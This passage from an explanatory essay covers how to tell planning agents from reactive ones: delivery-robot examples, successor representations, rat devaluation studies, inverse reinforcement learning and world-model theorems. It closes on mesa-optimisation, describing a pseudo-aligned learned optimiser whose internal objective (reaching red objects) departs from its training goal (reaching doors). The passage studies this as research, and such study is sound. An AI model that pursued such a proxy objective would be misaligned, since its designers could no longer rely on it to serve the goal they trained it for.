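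Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory at MIT, wandered around offices, picked up soda cans and brought them back to where it had started. Jonathan Connell designed it to keep no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour modules did not communicate with one another internally. One module drove the robot until its arm faced a can. The arm's module monitored the wheels and began to reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would take a can that a person handed to it.

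The robot Herbert found its way home by following rules such as turning left after going through a door southbound. It had one set of rules for the journey out and another for the journey back, and the distance between its fingers determined which set applied. That distance was the nearest thing Herbert had to a stored goal. Holding any object as wide as a soda can would presumably have sent it home too. Observers mistakenly thought Herbert was planning paths and building maps.

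The cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted much of this. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), he agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts can go only so far. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, objected that Brooks's systems contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and differ in having no central control. A later robot from the same laboratory, Toto, supports Müller's reading. Toto built a map out of small processing units, one for each landmark. To send it to a landmark, a higher layer activated that landmark's unit, and the activation spread through the map until it reached the robot's current position and indicated which way to travel. Toto therefore had a destination that could be changed, although no central planner consulted it.

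Herbert is therefore better evidence than Toto that competent behaviour needs no explicit goal, but only for one kind of task. Collecting cans suits a reactive design because the robot's surroundings provide a cue at every step. At the entrance, the delivery robot sees nothing that indicates what the rooms are worth. It can behave well there only because training or a designer has already accounted for what they are worth.

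Brooks held that representations exist only in the eye or mind of an observer. *Brooks*, a set of university course notes on the paper, equates this position with Dennett's intentional stance. The position is about right for the reactive delivery robot. When an observer says "it wants room A", the sentence refers to a pattern in which the robot's turns reliably end at A. It may also be shorthand for how rewards at A made those turns likely. It doesn't refer to a part of the robot. Even the pattern depends partly on the building. In a mirror-image building, with C and D on the left, the same two turns would lead to C, and the description would be false although nobody had altered the robot. When an observer says the same thing about the planning robot, the sentence can also refer to the robot's list.

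### Stored action values

Between a fixed policy and a planner lie several designs that keep more of the goal available. With a fixed policy, an engineer can change the goal only by retraining the robot or rewriting its rules. A robot that stores action values offers slightly more. Its table has six entries:

| Position | Choice | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance | left | 4 |
| Entrance | right | 3 |
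| Left junction | up | 4 |
| Left junction | down | 0 |
| Right junction | up | 2 |
| Right junction | down | 3 |

The robot reads the entries for its position and takes the highest. It compares scores, but it doesn't predict any outcomes when it acts, so it is still reactive. It can learn the table without a map, by Q-learning. After each step, this algorithm moves the stored value part of the way towards a better estimate:

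Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [reward + γ × highest Q in the next state − Q(s, a)]

where η is the learning rate.

Unlike preferences, these numbers are in units of reward, so they allow one kind of adjustment. If the owner introduces a penalty of 2 for using the left corridor, an engineer can subtract 2 from the first entry. Left is now worth 2 and right is still worth 3, so the robot immediately changes direction.

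Changing what a room is worth is harder. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive representations*, a survey of such designs, that a local change in the world changes many stored values, because each value summarises everything that comes afterwards. Suppose room A drops from 4 to 1. The engineer has to correct the entry for going up at the left junction and the entry for turning left at the entrance. In a large building, the engineer would have to correct an entry at every junction on the way to the room.

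On its own, the robot would slowly correct these entries through experience. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discount, the first delivery that earns less than expected lowers the junction's entry from 4 to 2.5 and leaves the entrance's entry unchanged. The second lowers the entrance's entry to 3.25, which is still above the 3 for going right. The third lowers it to 2.5, so the robot goes right on the fourth trip.

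Storing values can also rule out the best behaviour. Sutton and Barto describe a short corridor whose three positions look identical to the agent, although left and right are swapped in the middle one. Each step gives a reward of −1. An agent that usually takes its highest-valued action, with an occasional random move, needs more than 44 steps on average if that action is "right" and more than 82 if it is "left". A policy that goes right with probability 0.59 needs about 11.6 steps. An agent can represent this probability by storing a preference for each action, but not by ranking the two actions.

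### Goals as inputs

A goal-conditioned policy takes a description of the goal as an extra input, so it computes π(a | s, g) instead of π(a | s). Octo, the policy that Meta's researchers compared with V-JEPA 2-AC, takes a photograph as g. A delivery robot with a goal-conditioned policy would go left and up when g was "room A", and right and down when g was "room D".

In the usual training method, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the state that g describes, and the discount makes early arrival worth more. After training, a user can change the destination without altering the policy's parameters, provided the policy has learned to respond to the new goal or to sufficiently similar ones. But the user can only specify goals of the form "reach this state as fast as possible". The robot does not evaluate the rooms, so a user who wants a delivery to the most valuable room has to know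 which room that is.

The form in which the policy receives the goal turns out to matter a good deal. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, propose describing a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every state. Suppose the delivery robot can turn round and go back. Room A is then two steps from the entrance, one from the left junction, three from the right junction, none from itself, two from B, and four from C and D:

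room A = (2, 1, 3, 0, 2, 4, 4)

room D = (2, 3, 1, 4, 4, 2, 0)

These distances determine the agent's best possible values if its only reward is 1 on arrival. The value at distance d is then γᵈ, so with γ = 0.9 the value at the entrance is 0.81 for either room.

Park and colleagues prove that a policy that receives only such a list, instead of the original description of the goal, can still reach every goal optimally. They also prove that two observations of the same underlying state have the same list, so photographs of room A at noon and at dusk would give the policy the same input. For a goal photograph like V-JEPA 2-AC's, the list would leave out differences in lighting but keep the position of the robot's arm, because moving an arm takes time and so affects the distances.

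A robot can't list its distance from every possible camera image, so the practical version trains one network to encode states and another to encode goals. The dot product of the two encodings estimates value, and the goal's encoding is then the input to a separate policy. On 13 simulated tasks with physical measurements as inputs, using this goal encoding raised the average score under one training algorithm from 34 to 41 out of 100, while the best of four rival encodings scored 35. The effect varied between tasks, with the score for moving two cubes rising from 35 to 60 and the score for a four-legged robot dribbling a football falling from 47 to 31.

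With camera images, the new encoding was best or tied for best on five of seven tasks, but it scored zero on two button puzzles where the policy given the unprocessed goal image scored 22 and 65. Park and colleagues traced this to encoding the goal separately, which prevents the network from starting to compare the current image with the goal image in its first layer. When they made the policy with unprocessed images handle the two separately as well, it also scored zero.

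With these encodings, the goal description includes some of what a planner would compute. Distances reflect the building's layout, so they go out of date when the layout changes. One blocked corridor could change the description of every room beyond it.

### Separating visits from rewards

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, permits a wider range of new goals. A robot that uses it stores how often it expects to visit each state, and keeps the worth of each state in a separate list. For an action a in state s, the entry for a future state x is

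M(s, a, x) = expected [(1 if the next state is x) + γ × (1 if the one after that is x) + …]

and the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = sum over all states x of M(s, a, x) × R(x)

where R(x) is the reward for entering x. The robot can learn M by ordinary reinforcement learning if it replaces the reward with a counter that registers 1 at each visit to x. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) points out that the same table then predicts the future total of any signal whose immediate value in each state the agent knows. (Its definition also counts the present state, whereas the one used here starts with the next state, as Carvalho and colleagues do.)

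The trained delivery robot goes up at the left junction and down at the right one. The table below shows its expected visits to the rooms with γ = 0.9. It omits visits to the junctions, which earn no reward.

| Position and choice | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance, left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entrance, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Left junction, up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left junction, down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
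| Right junction, up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right junction, down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Turning left is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, the same returns that the planner found by simulating the routes. If room A drops from 4 to 1, the engineer changes one number in the list. Left is then worth 0.9, and the robot goes right on its next trip. The robot with stored values first had to make three deliveries that earned less than expected.

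It fails for some new goals, however. Suppose that room C becomes worth 10. At the entrance, the row for turning right contains no visits to C, because under the old policy the robot always went down to D after turning right. Right is still worth 2.7 and left 3.6, so the robot delivers to A. For the same reason, reversing the signs to get rid of rubbish sends this robot to C, as it did the planner that looked only one step ahead. Carvalho and colleagues note that the new estimates are inexact but usually an improvement and a good first guess.

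One remedy is to keep tables for several policies. If the robot once learned to deliver to C, it has a second table in which turning right leads to 0.9 visits to C, which makes the turn worth 9. For each action, the robot takes the highest value from any of its tables, then picks the action with the highest value overall. This method, generalised policy improvement, guarantees that the robot will do at least as well on the new task as any of the stored policies would, provided the tables are accurate and the new reward is a weighted combination of the ones used in training.

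Large problems have too many states for a table of visits, so agents for these problems use successor features, which predict how much of each feature in a set the agent will encounter. In an example from Carvalho and colleagues, a robot has learned to open a fridge, where it predicts apples and milk, and to open a drawer, where it predicts forks and knives. When asked for milk, it can give milk a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so opening the fridge gets the higher score. If milk were not among the features, the robot could not represent the request.

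The successor representation is as close as a reactive design comes to planning. It applies an explicit evaluation function, which an engineer can read and edit, to predicted outcomes. But the robot looks up these predictions instead of simulating them, and they are based on the old policy and the old building layout. If the door to room A jams, a planner needs one correction to its map, while the visit table needs corrections for every place where a route to A begins.

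### Learning when to plan

An agent can also have both a planner and a reactive policy and choose between them as it acts. In *When to Plan* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026), Labiosa and Hanna trained agents to make this choice in five simulated tasks. The planner used A*, a standard search method, and an accurate model of the task that the researchers supplied. The reactive policy consisted of four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the layouts the agent would face. It often performed poorly on the other half.

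The agents had to reach a goal in as little time as possible. Each action took one unit of time, and planning took an extra half unit for each step of search depth. A third component, the switch, decided whether to take one reactive action or to make and carry out a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs were the distance to the goal, its previous choice, a measure of the reactive policy's uncertainty based on the four networks' outputs, and a short history of all three. They didn't include the layout. Labiosa and Hanna trained the switch by reinforcement learning, so the aim of saving time shaped it as rewards shaped the delivery robot's turns.

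The table gives the average time per task, including planning time. The last column is the share of the switch's decisions that were reactive.

| Task | With the switch | Always reacting | Best fixed plan length | Reactive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
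| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

Switching was faster than any fixed strategy in all five tasks, though only slightly in two of them. The last column makes the agents look more reactive than they were, because a reactive decision covers one action and a plan covers many.

Removing the uncertainty measure raised the average time over the five tasks from 24.1 to 36.8, and removing the history raised it to 43.5. The switch made the agent react more often when planning used more resources, and stop planning altogether when every layout was familiar. Random disturbances to the agent's actions especially reduced its use of long plans, since errors build up while it carries out a long plan without looking again.

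In a final experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions while the switch was training. The switch called the planner in unfamiliar situations, the resulting plans became training data, and the networks' uncertainty fell. By the end, the agents always used the reactive policy. They no longer searched for a route to the goal, but their actions were similar to the planner's, so an observer could have described them as pursuing the same goal throughout.

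Labiosa and Hanna kept the agents' goal the same after this shift. Their switch would probably detect a change that made the scene look unfamiliar, because the networks' uncertainty would rise. But if room A lost its value and nothing else changed, the entrance would look the same, the networks' uncertainty would not rise, and a delivery robot with this kind of switch would have no signal to plan.

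## What can an agent's behaviour reveal about its goal?

The two delivery robots follow the same route every day, so watching them won't reveal which one has a list of rooms. An observer can tell them apart if room A loses its value, because the planner then goes somewhere else on its next trip, while the reactive robot keeps delivering to A. Psychologists devised the same kind of test for animals, whose goals are also hard to read directly.

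### Making the reward worthless

Early theorists of learning disagreed about what a rat learns when it presses a lever for food. Edward Thorndike held that the food strengthens a link between the situation and the response, but isn't itself part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to. As Drummond and Niv (2020) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, both theories predict that a trained rat will press the lever, but only Tolman's predicts that it will press less once the food is no longer desirable.

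Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested this on hungry rats. The rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind regardless of what they did. Adams and Dickinson then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, they did this by letting rats eat the food and making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

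In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats with an aversion to the food the lever delivered pressed it less than the control group did. The rats received the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in the other.

The design rules out some simpler explanations. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of illness can't account for the difference. The lever gave no food during the test, so the rats couldn't learn then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately: the lever produced this food, and this food was now bad. Abel and Ho cite devaluation experiments as a direct test of whether a goal combines with knowledge in this way.

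The result depends on how much the rats have practised. According to Drummond and Niv, rats with moderate training, such as four daily sessions, press much less after devaluation, while rats with extensive training, such as 15 sessions, keep pressing for food they no longer want. People do something similar when they have moved house and, distracted by talking to a passenger, take the turn to their old address.

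Habits can still respond closely to circumstances. *Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which rats had two levers and signals that indicated which one to press. Lithium chloride made some of the rats eat far fewer of the sugar pellets they had been working for. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed as often as the others and still chose the correct lever for each signal. They began to press less than the others only when the levers delivered pellets again. Choosing the correct action in each situation is therefore weak evidence that an agent is consulting a goal.

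Brain damage can switch a rat from one pattern to the other. Drummond and Niv write that heavily trained rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remained sensitive to devaluation. Lesions in the prelimbic cortex, part of the frontal lobe, had the opposite effect, and even moderately trained rats kept pressing after devaluation. The two ways of choosing seem to depend on different circuits, each of which can work without the other.

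### Why a rat might have both

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this pattern with a model that contains both a planner and a table of stored action values. In the paper's version of the task, pressing the lever delivers food to a tray, and the rat must then put its head into the tray to get it. The planner represents these steps separately and searches through them. The table holds only one number for each action, such as 1 for pressing the lever, with no record of what the number refers to. When the food becomes worthless, the planner's value for pressing drops to 0, but the stored value remains at 1.

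Each system also estimates how uncertain its values are, and the more certain one determines the value of an action. Early in training, the planner's values are more certain, because everything it learns about the task immediately affects all of them. Information passes back through stored values only one step at a time, which is why the delivery robot needed three disappointing trips to change its first turn. But each step the planner simulates adds some computational noise, which further training doesn't remove. After long training, the stored value of pressing the lever is more certain than the planner's, so pressing becomes a habit. The planner still controls entering the tray, because that action is one step closer to the food and needs less simulation.

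In simulations, the model reproduced both this pattern and the finding that rats working two levers for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. In the model, this sensitivity persists because experience is spread over more actions, which leaves the stored values less reliable.

Daw and colleagues aimed to match the overall pattern of results, not the exact rates of pressing. Some of the evidence is also thin. In the experiment they cite for the difference between the lever and the tray, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled healthy rats with two groups with lesions. The model is still conceptually important because in it both systems serve the same end, getting valuable food, and recommend the same action during ordinary training. Practice changes only whether the rat consults a representation of the food when it acts.

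A rat may fail the test for another reason. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, with half the rats learning the opposite order. After a session in which the sequence earned sugar water, half the rats received lithium chloride immediately and the other half received it six hours later, too late to make the sugar water less valuable to them. The next day, without any sugar water, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often.

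This looks like a habit followed by a goal-directed action. But in a second experiment, all the rats had the injection at once, and some tasted the sugar again before the test. These rats also cut back on the first action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat has to taste the sugar to learn that it is now unpleasant, and that a different process affects the action closest to the reward. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the planner's estimate of the sugar's value more certain, which allows that estimate to take over from the stored one. They predict that rats without a working store of habits wouldn't need the extra taste.

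According to Balleine and colleagues, the rats that had not tasted the sugar again were still using an old evaluation of it. Anyone running this kind of test on a machine therefore needs to check that the new value has reached the part that scores outcomes. Otherwise, a planner with outdated outcome values would look just like an agent that stores no outcome values.

### Two changes to the delivery building

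The delivery building allows two tests of this kind. In the first, room A becomes worthless and the corridors stay the same. In the second, room A is still worth 4, but the route that led to it now leads to room B, which is worth nothing. In both tests, an engineer corrects only the robot's stored item that describes the change, if it has one, and then sends the robot in from the entrance.

| Robot | Room A becomes worthless | The way to A now leads to B |
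|---|---|---|
| Planner that simulates whole routes | goes to D, worth 3 | goes to D, worth 3 |
| Successor representation | goes to D, worth 3 | goes to B, worth 0 |
| Stored action values | goes to A, worth 0 | goes to B, worth 0 |
| Fixed policy | goes to A, worth 0 | goes to B, worth 0 |

The planner has a separate entry for each fact, with the rooms' worth in a list and the corridors in a map, and it recomputes its route from both. The robot with a successor representation also lists the rooms' worth, but it stores the expected visits to each room separately. If the engineer changes A's worth to 0 in that list, turning left is worth 0 and turning right is worth 2.7. But when the corridor changes, the engineer can correct only the row of expected visits for going up at the left junction. The row for turning left at the entrance still contains 0.9 expected visits to A, which gives turning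 left a value of 3.6, so the robot turns left and ends up in B.

The last two robots have nowhere to record either change, because stored values and policies summarise what is worth doing without representing the outcomes themselves (Daw, *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*). The two robots behave identically in both tests, and only further practice would reveal a difference between them.

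*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on applied behaviour analysis for autism, predicts that when an outcome loses value, a planner will adjust at once, while an agent with stored values will adjust only after experiencing the devalued outcome. It predicts that an agent with a successor representation will adjust at once if the sequence of actions is well practised, but not if the sequence has recently changed.

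In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) ran both tests on simulated agents in a maze. For the reward test, an agent first explored the maze at random with no reward. The researchers then repeatedly placed it directly at one location, where it received a reward. When they returned it to the start, the agent with a successor representation immediately had values that pointed along the shortest path to the reward. An agent with ordinary stored values didn't, even though it could look one step ahead, because it had learned that the location was good but not how to get there from the start.

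In the other test, the researchers blocked the shortest path to a reward and let the agent discover the barrier only from the square next to it. Back at the start, the agent with the successor representation headed for the barrier, while a full planner took the detour. Russek and colleagues checked a wide range of settings and found none that would let a failing design pass. The failures therefore come from what each design stores, not from slow learning or poor tuning.

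These agents were small, and the researchers already knew how each one worked. With an unknown agent, we have to infer the mechanism from the test results, which is much less reliable. Adjusting to a new reward doesn't prove that an agent plans, since an agent with a successor representation can adjust too. A reactive policy could even pass both tests if it could observe the layout and what each room was worth, and had trained in many buildings where these varied. Failing a test doesn't rule out planning either. The hybrid robot that simulates one turn and looks up the value of the junction would still turn left when A became worthless, because its stored value of 4 for the left junction would be out of date.

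People appear to use a mixture of methods. In one study, 58 participants played a series of games in which they watched short sequences of pictures that ended in rewards. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the connections between pictures swapped, and said which starting picture they now preferred. Either swap reversed which starting picture was better, so a planner would have adjusted equally to both, and an agent relying on stored values wouldn't have adjusted to either.

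The participants adjusted to both changes, but more to the change in rewards. They also took longer to answer after a change in connections. A blend of planning and a successor representation can explain the difference in adjustment, but a blend of planning and stored action values can't, since it would weaken the response to both changes equally. A second experiment, in which participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, confirmed the pattern.

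### Using chance as the intervention

Experimenters don't always need to stop a task and alter it, because random events in the task can provide the changes. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, describes an example called the two-step task. A participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. On arrival, the participant chooses one of two aliens, which may give treasure. The probability of treasure differs between aliens and drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to learn.

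Trips that end on the unusual planet are informative because the two kinds of agent respond to them differently. Suppose the first ship, which usually flies to the red planet, lands on the green one, where an alien provides treasure. An agent that stores action values becomes more likely to choose the first ship again, because choosing it led to a reward. A planner becomes more likely to choose the second ship, which is more likely to reach the green planet. Most people's choices show both tendencies, and researchers can estimate a weight for each from a participant's record.

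This weight varies with memory load and age. Kool and colleagues report that participants' choices showed almost no sign of planning when they had to hold numbers in memory at the same time. Children's choices also show almost no sign of planning in this task, and planning increases through adolescence.

Participants' earnings are much less informative. Kool and colleagues simulated agents ranging from pure planners to pure users of stored values, and found no systematic relationship between how much an agent planned and how much reward it earned in the original version of the task. Comparing only final scores would therefore not have distinguished planners from agents that used stored values.

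### Why watching is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's ordinary behaviour, without intervening. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out a basic difficulty: a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything an agent does, because every policy then earns the maximum possible return and is therefore optimal.

Many other rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose an observer sees the delivery robot go left and up, and assumes that it is choosing the best route and that only the rooms matter. The observer can conclude only that room A is worth at least as much as each of the others. The true rewards of 4, 0, 2 and 3 meet this condition, but so do 1, 0, 0 and 0, or 400, 399, 0 and −7. Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards under which any departure from the observed behaviour would greatly reduce the agent's total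 reward. This gives a definite answer, but the preference comes from the observer rather than the data.

An observer can learn more when the building changes. If A is closed, the planner goes to D, and if D is closed too, it goes to C, which reveals the order in which it prefers the rooms. Uncertain routes reveal how strong those preferences are. Suppose the planner must choose between a certain trip to D and a new corridor that leads to A with probability p and otherwise to B. It prefers the corridor when 4p is greater than 3, so it switches at p = 0.75, which puts D at 0.75 on a scale where B is 0 and A is 1. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) notes that an observer can fully determine a reward function only by knowing the best policy in several environments.

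All of this assumes that the robot chooses well by its own standards. Without that assumption, very different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. They treated an agent's behaviour as the result of two unknowns, a reward function and a procedure for turning rewards into actions. For the delivery robot, one pair that fits is the true list and a procedure that picks the best route. Another is the same list with every sign reversed, so that A is worth −4, and a procedure that picks the worst route. A third is a zero reward and a hard-coded rule to go left and then up.

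Devaluing room A would reveal which robot is hard-coded, unless that robot's rule also covered this case. But no behavioural experiment can distinguish the other two, because the lowest number in the reversed list always belongs to the same room as the highest number in the original. If the engineer changes A to 0 in the original list and makes the corresponding change in the reversed list, both robots go to D.

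Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't use simplicity to rule out the reversed explanation, since reversing both the rewards and the procedure adds very little to the length of the description. The problem is worse for people, because an explanation that correctly separates a person's values from their mistakes is likely to be more complicated than one that treats every mistake as intended. To choose between explanations, the observer needs some assumption about which actions count as mistakes.

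This is less of a problem for a planner that somebody designed, because an engineer can read the program to see whether the search picks the highest score or the lowest. It matters more for people and for agents that learned their procedure in training. Richens and colleagues mention the extreme case of a policy that picks every action at random. An observer may be able to attribute particular beliefs and preferences to it, although it needs neither.

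### Goals that no reward describes

The search for a reward function can also fail because none exists. Abel and Ho discuss a 2021 result by Abel and other researchers about sets of acceptable policies, which divide all the ways an agent could behave into good and bad. A reward function expresses such a set if every good policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every bad one. Some sets have no such function, at least among Markov rewards, which depend only on the present step.

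A small example shows why. Suppose a robot passes through two wide halls, one after the other, and can keep to the left or the right in each. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it's the same in both halls. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right in the first hall, and c and d the rewards in the second, including any discount.

| Behaviour | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
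| left, left | yes | a + c |
| right, right | yes | b + d |
| left, right | no | a + d |
| right, left | no | b + c |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones, so both acceptable policies cannot have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. The owner could solve the problem by letting the reward depend on which side the robot had used before, but the reward would then depend on history.

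Suppose an observer watches two robots that both satisfy the owner, one that always keeps left and one that always keeps right. A reward for keeping to its own side perfectly explains each robot's behaviour, so the observer would conclude that they have opposite goals, even though the owner specified the same requirement for both.

Abel and Ho also report a later result, from 2023, that a Markov reward can represent preferences between policies exactly when those preferences satisfy five conditions. Four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical conditions for representing preferences by a utility, and the fifth concerns how preferences behave over time. An observer who looks for such a reward also assumes that the agent's goal meets these conditions.

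### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers measure how strongly an agent's behaviour points towards a goal, without trying to identify the mechanism behind it. One such measure, proposed by Matt MacDermott and colleagues in 2024, is how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it tends to pursue a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. An observer who assumes random choices gives the delivery robot's route, left and then up, a probability of 1/4. An observer who assumes that the robot reliably heads for the most valuable room gives the route a probability close to 1. The improvement is about a factor of four, or two bits, which is the maximum for two choices with two options each. A robot that tosses a coin at each junction would score zero. This measure makes the idea of a goal as a pattern in behaviour precise, but it gives both delivery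 robots the same score. The weight that researchers estimate in the two-step task instead measures how closely an agent's choices resemble a planner's, whatever the goal. Both measures depend on the situations in which the observer tests the agent.

### What competence implies about a world model

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices without looking inside the agent.

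The theorem concerns goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal as an input. The agent can fully observe the environment, which has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The environment's transition probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other, so the delivery building would need to allow return trips. The agent always chooses the same action for the same goal and history.

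A goal can be a single target, such as reaching room A, a sequence of targets in order, or a set of alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. The depth n is the number of targets in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, then for every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least 90% of the highest probability any agent could achieve.

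Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the observer's estimate. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition that happens half the time, the largest possible error is as follows:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
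| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Task depth matters more here than reliability. An agent that performs only half as well as possible on very long tasks must still encode a fairly accurate model, though its model of rare events may be poor. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 101, the error for a transition that happens 1% of the time could be as large as 1.5 percentage points. That is more than the probability itself, so the agent might not have learned about the transition at all.

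In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of choices. Suppose the turn towards room A works 70% of the time because the door sticks. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can sound its horn and then get through the door on at most k of its next 100 attempts, or flash its light and then get through on more than k. If k is 50, the second option is much more likely to succeed, so a competent robot flashes its light. If k is 90, it sounds its horn. The robot's choice switches when k is about 70, so the observer can infer that the turn works about 70% of the time. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each k, not the attempts that follow.

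Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. The theorem's conditions therefore seem stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

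Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues construct a policy for goals that the agent has to achieve immediately after its first action. This policy is optimal whatever the transition probability is, so an observer can't learn anything about the probability from it. Planning over several steps, or behaving as if one did, does require information about the environment.

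*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise, the robot with the sticking door could meet the condition by tossing a coin to pick between the two alternatives. These cover every possible number of successes, so the robot would be right half the time, whatever k is. It would achieve at least half the best possible probability without knowing anything about the door.

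Below that limit, an observer can still recover a less accurate model. For the transition that happens half the time, with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.12 for an agent that randomises, compared with 0.07 for one that doesn't. Cifuentes also shows that competence on a smaller range of goals is enough, using queries that combine only two alternative sequences at a time instead of the vast number in the original queries.

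Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem shows a general agent must learn a world model. This contradicts Brooks's view that the world can serve as its own model, if that view is about agents with many long-term goals. It doesn't affect the robot Herbert, which only collected soda cans. The theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model but, as they note, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could extract a model from it, even though the table never predicts anything.

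The theorem doesn't help find an agent's goal either, because it assumes that the observer already knows the goal and can change it at will. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems, each of which derives a policy, a goal or a model from the other two. Planning derives the policy, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal, and their procedure derives the model. An observer who sees only what an agent does would therefore also need its model, meaning what it expects to happen, to derive its goal.

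## What has been found inside trained game-playing networks?

A planner and a large enough table of correct actions can behave identically, so telling them apart requires looking inside them. In a neural network, that means working out what thousands or millions of learned numbers compute together. Researchers have made the most progress with networks that play games, where the rules are simple and a computer can usually check which move is best.

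Most of these studies look for learned internal search, which is planning that arises inside a trained network without a built-in planner. Such a search needs some way to tell good plans from bad ones, and a goal could naturally be represented there. But that goal would come from training and might not match the one the designers intended.

### Mesa-optimisation

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for network parameters that score well. If the resulting network also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is the counterpart of "meta"). The base objective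 is what training selects for, usually expected return in reinforcement learning. The mesa-objective is what the network uses to compare options in its own search. Both can differ from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from the agent's actions.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a thing is optimised for from what it optimises. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. The reactive delivery robot is similar, because a search produced it but it doesn't search itself.

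Training selects a mesa-objective indirectly, by keeping whatever internal objective led to good scores. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes where it earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes, so training can't distinguish them. If the agent then enters a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser like this pseudo-aligned.

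To show that a network is a mesa-optimiser, researchers need evidence of both a search and an objective that the search uses. Searches have been much easier to find than objectives.

### A Sokoban network that behaves like a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets.

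In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game with an actor-critic method. The actor learned from the same kind of update as REINFORCE, with the critic's value estimate as the baseline. The network had no world model and no search procedure. Its three layers each stored 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network ran through the three layers three times, and it kept the stored numbers for the next move. This design allowed the network to compute something gradually, but didn't specify what it should compute.

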